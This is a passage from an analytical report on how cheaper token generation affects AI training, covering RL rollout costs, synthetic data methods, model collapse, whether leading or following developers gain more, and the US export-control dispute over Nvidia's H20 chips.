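The value of a cost saving in points follows from two numbers, the extra RL that the saving pays for and the slope of the curve. With rollouts at 70% of the cost of RL, as before, the same budget buys 1.54 times as much RL if they become twice as cheap and 2.70 times as much if they become ten times as cheap. On the straight part of a curve,

$$\text{points gained} = \text{points per tenfold step} \times \log_{10}(\text{increase in RL})$$

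The base-10 logarithms of 1.54 and 2.70 are 0.187 and 0.432. At Ord's shallow slope of 15 points per step, the developer gains 15 × 0.187 = 2.8 points from the smaller saving and 15 × 0.432 = 6.5 points from the larger one. Doubling the slope doubles both gains. The last two rows of the table use the standard ScaleRL curve, again with an assumed start of 30%.

| Curve | Rollouts 2× cheaper | Rollouts 10× cheaper |
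|---|---|---|
| Shallow line, 15 points per tenfold step | 2.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Steep line, 30 points per tenfold step | 5.6 points | 13.0 points |
| ScaleRL, from the midpoint (2,542 GPU-hours) | 6.1 points | 11.5 points |
| ScaleRL, near the ceiling (16,000 GPU-hours) | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

The capability gained from cheaper rollouts depends more on the position on the curve than on the size of the saving. Halving the cost of rollouts in the middle of the ScaleRL curve adds eight times as much capability as cutting it to a tenth near the top. On either straight line, a tenfold saving adds only 2.3 times as much as a twofold one.

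Microsoft's and Cognition's results suggest that large runs are still on the rising part of their curves, at least in coding, so the first three rows are the better guide for them. On the shallow line, a tenfold fall in rollout costs would add slightly more points than SWE-2 gained over Kimi K3, and a twofold fall about half as much. But points on different tests aren't interchangeable. SWE-2 is only 7.2 points below the maximum on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so it couldn't gain 13 there. On Terminal-Bench 4, gaining 13 points would still leave it more than 17 behind GPT-6 Astra.

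## What cheaper generation adds through synthetic data

In RL, a rollout of thousands of tokens may end in a single pass or fail. Developers can also train a model on generated text as they would on human text, teaching it to predict every token. They get this text by keeping a model's correct answers, having a model rewrite existing documents, or collecting the output of a stronger or more specialised model. The cost of generating the text ranges from a few per cent of the cost of training on it to many times as much, and the value of cheaper tokens varies just as widely.

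### Keeping the correct answers

Rejection sampling usually starts with questions whose answers the developer knows, so a program can delete every solution with a wrong final answer before training. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a 2022 paper by Zelikman and colleagues, who called it STaR.

Generation was already a bottleneck for this method in 2024, when Meta built Llama 3. Meta's engineers sampled many answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They more than doubled the throughput of this stage by allocating KV cache memory to each answer as it grew and storing each prompt only once for all its answers.

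Each time the number of answers doubles, the best one improves by less. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 answers averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 averages 1.87, and the best of 40 averages 2.16.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about 800,000 samples in the fine-tuning round between its two main stages of RL. Most were reasoning problems solved by a model that had already been through RL, so the round passed on skills learned through RL. Moonshot applied a similar idea to agents later that year. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates tools, agents and tasks, runs them in real and simulated environments, and produces verified examples of tool use.

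Filtering also changes the mix of problems. Suppose a model solves easy questions in 90% of attempts and hard ones in 5%. Ten attempts per question yield, on average, nine correct solutions to each easy question and half a solution to each hard one. If the developer keeps at most one solution per question, it ends up with solutions to almost all the easy questions but only 40% of the hard ones. With 100 attempts per question, it has solutions to 99% of the hard ones. Cheaper generation therefore mostly adds hard problems to the training set, provided the checker is good enough to keep out wrong solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

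### Rewriting documents

Good text is scarce, and a model learns less from it with each repetition. Moonshot's answer was to have a language model rewrite its best material before pre-training K2. Its pipeline for factual text has three steps:

1. Prompts ask the rewriting model for versions in different styles and from different perspectives, without changing the facts.
2. The pipeline splits a long document into segments, and the model rewrites them in order, with the earlier text available as context. The pipeline then joins the segments together.
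3. A check compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source.

For mathematics, Moonshot rewrote documents in the style of study notes and translated good material from other languages into English.

To test the method, the company trained an early version of K2 on the same factual material in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes over it | SimpleQA accuracy |
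|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

The first rewritten version added 3.6 points, and the other nine together added 1.6. Generating ten versions instead of one therefore increased the gain by less than half. Moonshot rewrote each of its large collections at most twice, which suggests it didn't think more versions were worthwhile. It also listed factual errors and hallucinations among the unsolved problems of using the method more widely.

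### Learning from stronger and more specialised models

Developers of open models now use the output of stronger models at several stages of training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, including new synthetic data from stronger open models and the developer's own models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a model family unrelated to Moonshot's K2, reports using Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to write tasks and to solve them.

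Synthetic data can be harder than anything the teacher model did in one go. For K2-Horizon, the developers gave the teacher successive code changes from a software project, one at a time. They then joined its solutions into a single session of hundreds of thousands of tokens and trained the student on it.

A developer that already has the strongest model has no better teacher to copy, but it can make specialist teachers by training copies of its own model with RL, each in one field. It then trains a single model to match all of them. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot built nine teachers for K3, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. According to Lambert, this approach began with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and has spread to DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models.

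These developers use on-policy distillation, as Reflection did to merge Beam's two specialists: the student attempts a task, and the teacher for that kind of task calculates how probable it finds each token. A common form of the resulting reward for token *aₜ* is

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a_t)}$$

If the student gave a token a 10% probability and the teacher gives it 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 1%, the reward is about −2.3. Moonshot limits the size of these rewards to keep training steady, according to a newsletter's review of the *Kimi K3* report.

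A 30,000-token attempt gives the student 30,000 corrections, where ordinary RL might give it one score. The corrections also address the student's own mistakes, which might never appear in a teacher's solutions. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports that the same approach combined specialist agents into one model with 35 billion weights that performed on par with trillion-weight models.

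Much of the capability in such a model comes from the RL that produced the specialists. Distillation combines the specialists' capabilities in one model. When a developer instead distils a large model into a small one, the main result is a cheaper model, and the frontier does not advance.

### When generation costs more than training

The arithmetic depends on four quantities. Let the generating model use *T* weights for each token and the model in training use *S*. The developer generates *k* tokens for each one it keeps and makes *E* passes over the kept text. For each kept token, generation takes 2*Tk* FLOP and training takes 6*SE*, so

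$$\frac{\text{generation}}{\text{training}} = \frac{2Tk}{6SE} = \frac{Tk}{3SE}$$

Generation costs more than training when *Tk* is greater than 3*SE*. The table applies this to a model with 30 billion active weights, trained for one pass over the data. The last column shows how much the combined cost of generation and training falls if generation becomes ten times cheaper.

| Generating model | Tokens generated per token kept | Generation divided by training | Saving from 10× cheaper generation |
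|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, rewriting | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 30 billion weights | 4 | 1.3 | 51% |
| 30 billion weights | 20 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 300 billion weights | 4 | 13.3 | 84% |

Training on the text four times would divide every ratio by four. Using the text to train several models also spreads the cost of generating it. Unlike rollouts, synthetic text doesn't go stale when the weights change.

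As in RL, generation takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026) used a model with 1.7 billion weights to write 486 billion tokens, at about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100. Counting only the tokens written, that is about 31 trillion operations per second, or 3% of the chip's peak. If training runs at 30% of peak, the 3-billion-weight rewriter in the first row takes nearly a third as much chip time as training. Some of that time may be almost free if a laboratory generates data on serving chips that would otherwise be idle, as Patel and AJ found one doing.

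In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only processes it. Each token takes 2*S* operations for the student to generate, 2*T* for the teacher to process and 6*S* for training. If the teacher and student are the same size, generation accounts for 20% of the operations, but 60% of the chip time at the illustrative utilisation rates used earlier for RL (5% for generation and 30% for everything else).

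Generation can account for most of the compute in one of these stages and still be a tiny part of the training total. Generating a set of 800,000 answers, as in R1, would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations with a model the size of K2, which has 32 billion active weights. This assumes 10,000 tokens per answer and four tokens generated for each one kept. Pre-training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a thousand times as many. A lab with enough questions and ways to check the answers could make the set a hundred times larger without cheaper tokens.

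Cheaper generation would matter most if developers wanted very large models to write trillions of tokens for pre-training. At the ratio in the last row, nobody would do this unless the text was far better than a small model's.

### Many cheap answers or a few expensive ones

In 2024, Bansal and colleagues compared two Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, to see which was the better generator on a fixed compute budget. The smaller model needs a third of the arithmetic per token, so it can write three solutions with the compute the larger one uses for one. They gave the smaller model 3 attempts at each maths problem and the larger model 1 in a low-budget test, then 30 and 10 in a high-budget test.

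Whether the weaker model solves more problems for the same cost depends on how much weaker it is. Suppose the strong model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the weak one in 15%, and three weak attempts cost as much as one strong attempt. The three weak attempts succeed at least once 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the strong attempt. On a harder problem, where the rates are 2% for the strong model and 0.5% for the weak one, three weak attempts reach only 1.5%. For hard problems, the weaker model does better roughly when its success rate is more than a third of the stronger model's, or more generally when its success rate is lower by a smaller factor than its cost.

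On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller model solved 11% more problems on the low budget and 6% more on the high one. It also produced far more distinct correct solutions per problem. But human reviewers found that 7% more of its accepted solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Training on the weaker model's solutions still gave better results. A separate model with 7 billion weights scored about 6% higher on MATH, in relative terms, at both budgets. On GSM-8K, a set of easier school problems, the advantage fell from 4.2% to 1.3% as the budget grew. Even the 27-billion-weight model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. This is useful to a leading developer because the generator doesn't have to be better than the model in training.

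The GSM-8K result also suggests that when tokens get cheaper for everyone, the strong model's sounder reasoning counts for more, because extra coverage adds little once that model has enough attempts to solve nearly every problem. The experiment compared models of similar design on short maths problems with known answers, so it is weak evidence about long agent tasks, where a small model's success rate may be close to zero. The developers of K2-Horizon and A.X K2 chose strong models as teachers.

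Instead of generating training data with a model, developers can pay people for it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two options on budgets of $100 to $1,000. It adds a $13,000 tier for human data alone, because the smaller budgets buy too few human examples to train on usefully. The $13,000 buys 10,000 examples, at $1.30 each. A model's 1,000-token answer costs a tenth of a cent at $1 per million tokens. Where a model's answers are good enough, they are already so much cheaper than human ones that a further price cut hardly affects the choice.

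### How much rewritten text helps

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta and Virginia Tech ran the largest controlled study of synthetic text in pre-training, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, and compared ordinary web pages with rewritten pages and with "textbooks" that a model composed from keywords or outlines.

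Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. But at larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss (a measure of prediction error) as web text alone with 5 to 10 times less training. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

The 5-to-10-fold figure leaves out the cost of rewriting. When one-third of the tokens are rewritten once, generation adds *T*/(9*S*) to the cost of training, where *T* is the number of weights in the rewriter and *S* the number in the model being trained. The rewriter in the main experiments had about 7 billion weights, so generation adds 78% to the cost of training a 1-billion-weight model and reduces a fivefold gain to 2.8-fold. If generation also uses the chips only a sixth as efficiently as training does, it adds 467%,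 and the fivefold gain becomes a small loss. For a model with 30 billion active weights, the same rewriter adds between 3% and 16%, depending on how efficiently generation uses the chips. The cost of generation therefore determines whether the method lowers the total cost of training a single small model, but it makes little difference for a large one.

Large models may gain less from synthetic data, though. Kang and colleagues found that bigger models tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well, and their trends cover only models far smaller than frontier ones. They also used unfiltered web text, which rewriting can improve more than it can the carefully selected text a leading developer would use.

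Niklaus and colleagues used stronger comparisons. They trained models on 21 billion tokens, normally half rewritten and half original, and averaged the scores on 12 tests. The best web collection, DCLM, scored 13.8, and most older rewriting methods did no better. Turning documents into maths problems, tables, question lists or tutorials raised the score to between 14.3 and 15.3, and the best version of their final dataset reached 17.2.

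Part of that gain comes from matching the format of the tests. Rewriting pages as tables, each followed by a question, raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered scores on two tests of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking this effect for a general improvement in the data. Format matching may also explain why they found that 60% to 80% rewritten text worked best, while Kang and colleagues, who measured prediction error on ordinary prose, found that 30% did.

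Both studies found that the benefit of a larger rewriter soon levels off. The scores below are for models trained on text rewritten by five sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

| Weights in rewriter | Score of model with 1.2 billion weights | Score of model with 6.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 1 billion | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 4 billion | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| 12 billion | 14.7 | 17.1 |
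| 27 billion | 14.8 | 16.7 |

Repeated runs differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the differences above 1 billion weights are mostly noise. Kang and colleagues found a higher threshold. In their tests, a rewriter with 8 billion weights beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, found little benefit above 3 billion. The threshold seems to depend on the prompt, since Niklaus and colleagues found that one elaborate prompt needed a model with 4 billion weights.

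Rewriting text now takes little enough compute for almost any developer of large models to do it. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 GPU-hours for their 486 billion tokens. REWIRE, an earlier dataset made with a 70-billion-weight model, took about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion. If Reflection had rewritten 30% of Beam's 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens at Niklaus and colleagues' rate, it would have needed about 216,000 H100-hours, or 7% of the 3.2 million GPU-hours it used for pre-training. At REWIRE's rate it would have needed about 6.3 million, or about twice the pre-training total. Reflection's chips were newer and faster than H100s, so both shares would be smaller in practice. Most of the difference between the two rates came from using a smaller model, which any developer can do without better chips or inference software.

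Rewriting is most valuable to a developer that has plenty of chips but is running out of good text, because more pre-training on the old text couldn't provide the same gain. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures the gain in effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same result. Its method, SynPro, produced up to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the original text, without using a stronger teacher model. At that maximum, a collection worth two billion fresh tokens when repeated would be worth about ten billion with SynPro.

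### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on model output degrade. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), in which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a model on real data, a second on the output of the first, and so on. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), errors built up from one model to the next, and rare events disappeared permanently.

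Rare events vanish because of sampling. If a phrase makes up one in 10,000 sentences and the developer generates 10,000 sentences, the phrase has a 37% chance of never appearing. A model trained only on those sentences doesn't learn to produce it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the end result as a repetitive model that writes only what is most probable. Generating more text in each round delays this, so cheaper tokens help a little, but they can't restore what an earlier round lost.

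Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Their remedy was to add each round's output to the existing data and keep all the real text. A toy calculation shows why this works. In it, the "model" is just an estimate of an average, and each generation draws the same number of new samples. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first generation's error.

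| Training data for each generation | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | 100 |
| 1% fresh real data, the rest from the previous model | 9.2 | 44 |
| 10% fresh real data | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 30% fresh real data | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All real and generated data so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

When each generation replaces the data, its random error adds to all the earlier ones. When data accumulates, generation *i* contributes 1/*i* of the total, so its error is weighted by 1/*i*², and these weights never sum to more than 1.65. The table also shows why a small amount of real text isn't enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), citing recent research, likewise reports that small fixed shares of human data fail to stop collapse, while sufficient amounts prevent it. It is still unknown how much a large language model needs. Real models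 also have systematic biases, which don't average out like random errors.

Researchers widely agree that training only on unfiltered model output eventually fails, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case. No serious developer trains this way. Rejection sampling adds outside information through the check, and rewriting adds it through the source document. Kang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Rewritten text caused no degradation at any scale they tested, while the textbooks, which a model wrote mostly from its own knowledge, caused some of the damage that collapse theory predicts. But they tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so their study doesn't rule out slow damage over many generations of models.

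Niklaus and colleagues also found that models still needed original text. Models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for those trained on an equal mixture of tutorials and web pages. For maths problems, the difference was only 0.1.

Even a single round of generation can produce text with too little variety. When Niklaus and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen 3 turn pages into maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2, another small model, followed the instructions much less reliably, and only 68% of a sample of its outputs had complete solutions, but the model trained on its more varied text performed better. K2-Horizon's developers also prioritised variety, and many of their pipelines didn't check final answers, relying on real source material to keep the data sound. Skipping the check avoids wasting compute on rejected answers,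 but it would be dangerous in RL, where training pushes the model towards answers the grader wrongly rewards.

Rewritten text works best when mixed with real text, so the supply of real text limits how much rewritten text a developer can use. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of good human text could add about 4.3 trillion rewritten tokens if the best share of rewritten text is 30%, or 15 to 40 trillion at the 60% to 80% that Niklaus and colleagues favour. Adding more than that would make the model worse, even if the tokens were free.

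## Whether leading or following developers gain more

Cheaper generation can improve every developer's models without changing the gap between leaders and followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of a fall in the cost of training. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives each developer more performance for the same money. Followers reach the leaders' old results while the leaders use the same saving to improve further.

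If a leader has ten times a follower's RL compute, and scores rise 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the leader is 15 points ahead. If rollouts make up 70% of the cost of RL and their cost halves, both developers gain 2.8 points. The gap is still 15 points, and the follower has covered less than a fifth of the distance to the leader's old score.

The gap between leader and follower narrows if the leader is close to a performance ceiling. On the standard ScaleRL curve, the same saving adds 6.1 points for a follower at the midpoint and 0.5 for a leader near the top. Pilz and colleagues also expect ceilings to help smaller developers catch up. But a ceiling on one test needn't apply to harder ones. Cognition's SWE-2 came close to GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests but got less than half of Astra's score on the hardest. A small lead can also be very valuable where models compete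 directly, as in financial trading.

### What makes a saving favour one side

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a simple way to separate savings that help everyone equally from those that help large developers more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability to its training compute *F* by a straight line,

$$\text{capability} = k \log_{10} F + b$$

An improvement that raises *b* adds the same amount to the score at every compute budget, while one that raises *k* adds more at larger budgets. Suppose *k* is 15 and *b* is 0, and a follower has 1,000 units of compute and a leader has 100,000. The follower scores 45 and the leader scores 75. Raising *b* by 5 takes them to 50 and 80, so the gap stays at 30. Raising *k* to 18 instead takes them to 54 and 90, so the gap grows to 36.

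If progress in pre-training mostly works the second way, large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain at tens of thousands of times for developers at the compute frontier, and closer to the gain from better hardware for smaller developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute drives most progress at the frontier, while better techniques matter most below it, where they fit existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models. Both results concern training in general, so neither shows who gains more from cheaper generation.

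A saving in generation favours large developers if it grows with model size or rollout length. It favours small developers if it lowers the number of chips needed to start, or works on chips that are cheap or far apart.

Who gains more also depends on the share of compute each developer spends on RL, and this doesn't always favour the leader. A leader that spends half its training compute on RL, and 70% of that half on generation, can do 1.21 times as much training in total when generation becomes twice as fast. A firm that starts from an open base model does no pre-training, so it can do 1.54 times as much. The leader can expand its RL by the same factor, but only if it puts all the compute it saves into RL.

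### Four methods compared

Low-precision generation slightly favours followers. It halves the data that chips must read for models of every size, but the memory it frees matters most on small systems. On a single 80-gigabyte chip, a model with 32 billion weights leaves 16 gigabytes for the KV cache at 16 bits and 48 at 8 bits, enough to run three times as many rollouts at once. For a leader that spreads a trillion weights over 64 such chips, the space left on each chip grows from 49 gigabytes to 64, a gain of less than a third. Coarse rounding also causes a mismatch between generation and training that is worse in long rollouts, and leaders train on the longest ones.

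Asynchronous RL favours leaders because it removes waiting, which grows with the length and variety of the tasks. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 for maths and science, and 93 for software engineering, with 249 turns. A chip that finished a 2-minute rollout and then waited for a 93-minute one would be idle 98% of the time. A small laboratory that trains only on maths has much less waiting to remove. But asynchronous RL also tolerates slightly old weights, so followers can generate rollouts on distant machines, which synchronous training rules out.

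Running RL on a mix of chips favours developers who own chips that are poor at training. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran asynchronous RL on two types of Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The H800 has far more arithmetic capacity, while the H20 reads memory faster.

| | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 148 | 756 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 2 |
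| Rental price per hour | $1.85 | $5.28 |
| Cost of generating a token (cheaper chip = 1) | 1 | 2.7 |
| Cost of training on a token (cheaper chip = 1) | 3.1 | 1 |

The scheduler assigns chips to generation or training, splits the model among them, and limits how old the rollouts may get. It starts by giving all the arithmetic capacity to training, then shifts chips until training and generation take equally long. On the same budget, the mixed system trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. A mixed set of 32 chips costing $86.64 an hour matched the speed of 24 H800s costing $126.72 an hour.

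Those tests used models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights and at most 56 chips. The link between the two kinds of chip was slow, and sending new weights took 13.5% of the training time, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone. For the two larger models, each transfer took about eight seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would need more than two hours per update, so a leader would need a much faster network or a way to send only the weights that changed. Leaders can buy both, and they also own many older chips. The method therefore helps followers most when export rules or prices leave them with few other chips.

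Distillation gives followers the clearest advantage, because it lets them copy results they couldn't have produced themselves. DeepSeek used 800,000 answers in R1's fine-tuning round. Buying that many, at 10,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, would cost $120,000. Any developer that can afford to train on the answers can already afford to buy them, so cheaper tokens add little. Followers are limited instead by leading developers, which can hide their models' reasoning or cut off customers who copy it, and by imitation itself, which rarely makes a model better than the one it copies. Leaders use distillation mainly to merge their own specialist models, and training those specialists with RL costs much more than distilling them.

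### The case for leaders

The largest RL runs now need more chips than most developers have, and only a very large saving on inference would make up for a smaller cluster. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for Beam, and MiniMax describes a cluster of 10,000. On 512 of the same chips, Beam's four-week run would take about 82 weeks. If inference is 82% of the work and becomes twice as fast, the run would still take about 48 weeks, and by then the base model and many of the tasks would be out of date.

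In November 2026, Lambert said that complete post-training at the frontier was "rapidly becoming less accessible", much as pre-training looked at the start of 2023. He listed several costs that small experiments don't show, including long rollouts, language-model graders and tasks that take hours or days. Monitoring models' reasoning for dangerous behaviour also takes compute, which OpenAI put at about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Lambert thinks the problem is solvable, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

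These are all costs of inference or of processes that run alongside it, so cheaper generation would make frontier post-training more affordable. But leaders respond to lower costs by lengthening rollouts and adding graders, which is a problem for followers because the complete recipe can then cost more even as each token costs less.

Cheaper tokens also make other expenses a larger share of the total. A set of 10,000 coding tasks at $5,000 each costs $50 million, whether the buyer trains on 500 chips or 50,000. A leader can spread that cost over more rollouts, models and customers. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest developers may design their own chips and keep their best algorithms private, which can give them savings that followers never get.

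### The case for followers

Followers no longer have to build all their own software, because free programs such as vLLM handle generation and open libraries handle RL. These tools would have taken a small team years to build. When vLLM's developers make generation faster, the team gets the speedup with its next software update. Leaders benefit less from the same update because they already have large teams tuning private software.

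Open base models remove an even larger cost. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and Cognition built SWE-2 on Kimi K3, so neither paid to pre-train a model with a trillion weights or more. They could put almost all their spending into RL in a single field, where better generation helps most. But they depend on Moonshot continuing to release its weights, and they start each project from a model that the leading laboratories may already have surpassed.

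Using scattered machines is a third way for following developers to enter the field, and it works better for RL than for pre-training. In pre-training, the chips have to exchange large amounts of data at every step, whereas a rollout generator can work alone for minutes or hours and needs only new weights from the trainer. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, using rollouts generated on volunteers' machines around the world. Because the company didn't control those machines, it needed a way to check that each rollout came from the right model.

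Distributed RL gets harder as models grow. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight model takes about nine minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and a trillion-weight model takes 4.4 hours. Sending only the changes, which made transfers about seven times as fast in AReaL-DTE, would cut the 4.4 hours to under 40 minutes. But every site would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each to hold the trillion-weight model, so few volunteers could take part. INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on the model it started from, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's much larger successor on 512 chips in one cluster. Distributed RL clearly works, but so far it has done more to widen participation than to help following developers catch up.

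Followers probably save the most compute on experiments. In Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs took only a small part of R&D compute, and much of the rest went on finding out what works. A follower that reads published results can skip many of those tests. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find and test the ScaleRL recipe, and another developer can use it in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, about 4% as much. That developer will still need to run some experiments, because a recipe that works on one model can fail on another.

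For well-known tasks with good tests, these advantages seem strong enough to keep followers close to the frontier. They help much less with the hardest tasks, where nobody has yet published a training method and no stronger model exists to copy.

### The H20 dispute

The US government faced much the same question when it decided which chips Nvidia could sell to China. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with export limits that mainly restricted arithmetic speed. The chip is slow at training, but in some inference tasks it beats the H100, which the US had already banned from export to China. Selling H20s helps Chinese developers build frontier models if inference is a large part of that work, but if inference is mostly used to serve customers, the sales mainly help China use the models it already has.

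In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued for a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. It said the existing limits were set when inference mattered little for frontier development, but developers now used it for synthetic data and RL. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. IFP said the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, so the order would have matched roughly 1.6 million H100s for inference but only about 190,000 in raw computing power. Huawei's best chip reached about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and Huawei lacked the parts to make enough of them. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so halting the order would also free factory capacity for American buyers. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the criteria for which chips need an export licence.

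In *Ban the H20*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala argued that the shift towards inference also suited China because older chips remained useful for it. He wrote that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of a new one's inference performance, and that many Chinese companies had older chips in scattered clusters that were poorly suited to pre-training. He wanted export controls before China could stockpile more chips, because inference chips take so long to become obsolete.

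Somala's calculation of China's total capacity is less convincing. He suggests that with a fifteenth of the hardware and 30 times the efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the US. The efficiency figure comes from comparing the costs of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had published its main techniques, so American developers could adopt them, and the advantage would then largely disappear.

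Others opposed the sales without accepting that H20s would push the frontier forward. Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, worried mainly about deployment, since more chips would let China run more agents and serve more users. A ban could therefore make sense on either view of generation, so support for a ban doesn't show which view is right.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* set out the best argument he could find for selling H20s to China, though he wasn't sure he accepted it. He said a country with only H20s couldn't build a competitive frontier model. American policy had so far targeted frontier development and left China free to use AI in its economy. Banning a chip sold for deployment would suggest that the US now wanted to hold back Chinese growth in general, and China might respond with sabotage, a state-run AI programme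 or tighter controls on rare materials. The US had little reason to take that risk if it was already winning. Continued sales would also keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's software and delay closer integration of Chinese chips and models.

Leicht raised two objections to his own argument. Every H20 that serves customers can free a better chip for training, so China's total computing power may be what matters. H20s could also free Huawei's chips for export, and those chips would compete with American ones.

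Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake in the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, complained that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), written about a later and more powerful chip, argued, however, that a shortage of manufacturing equipment was holding Chinese chipmakers back and that Beijing would guarantee them customers whatever Nvidia sold.

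The AReaL-Hex results partly support both IFP's and Leicht's technical claims. The H20 generated tokens for RL at little more than a third of the H800's cost, so IFP was right that it was useful for building models. H20s alone did badly, which supports Leicht, but Chinese companies had stockpiled H800s that they could combine with them. Training on H20s may also be possible. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 of them could do the arithmetic of Kimi K2's pre-training in about 78 days, though large groups of H20s may not reach that utilisation.

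The number of chips sold matters much more than how well developers combine them. IFP estimated in October 2025 that if the US banned all chip exports, US companies would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2026 with no smuggling, and about 12 times as much with some smuggling. Combining chips well gives a gain of only 1.5 times.

### What the US did

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia faced a $5.5 billion charge as a result (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The government began to issue licences in July, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in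 that quarter (Fortune, 2025). Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put the policy into effect in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences with case-by-case review and capped exports of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the US.

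The January rule limits memory bandwidth, as IFP had wanted, but sets the limit at 6,500 gigabytes per second, about 1.6 times the H20's bandwidth. Its limit on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak arithmetic rate multiplied by the number of bits in each number, is almost nine times the H20's level. American policy had gone from restricting a chip that was good only at inference to allowing, under conditions, one that was good at both inference and training.

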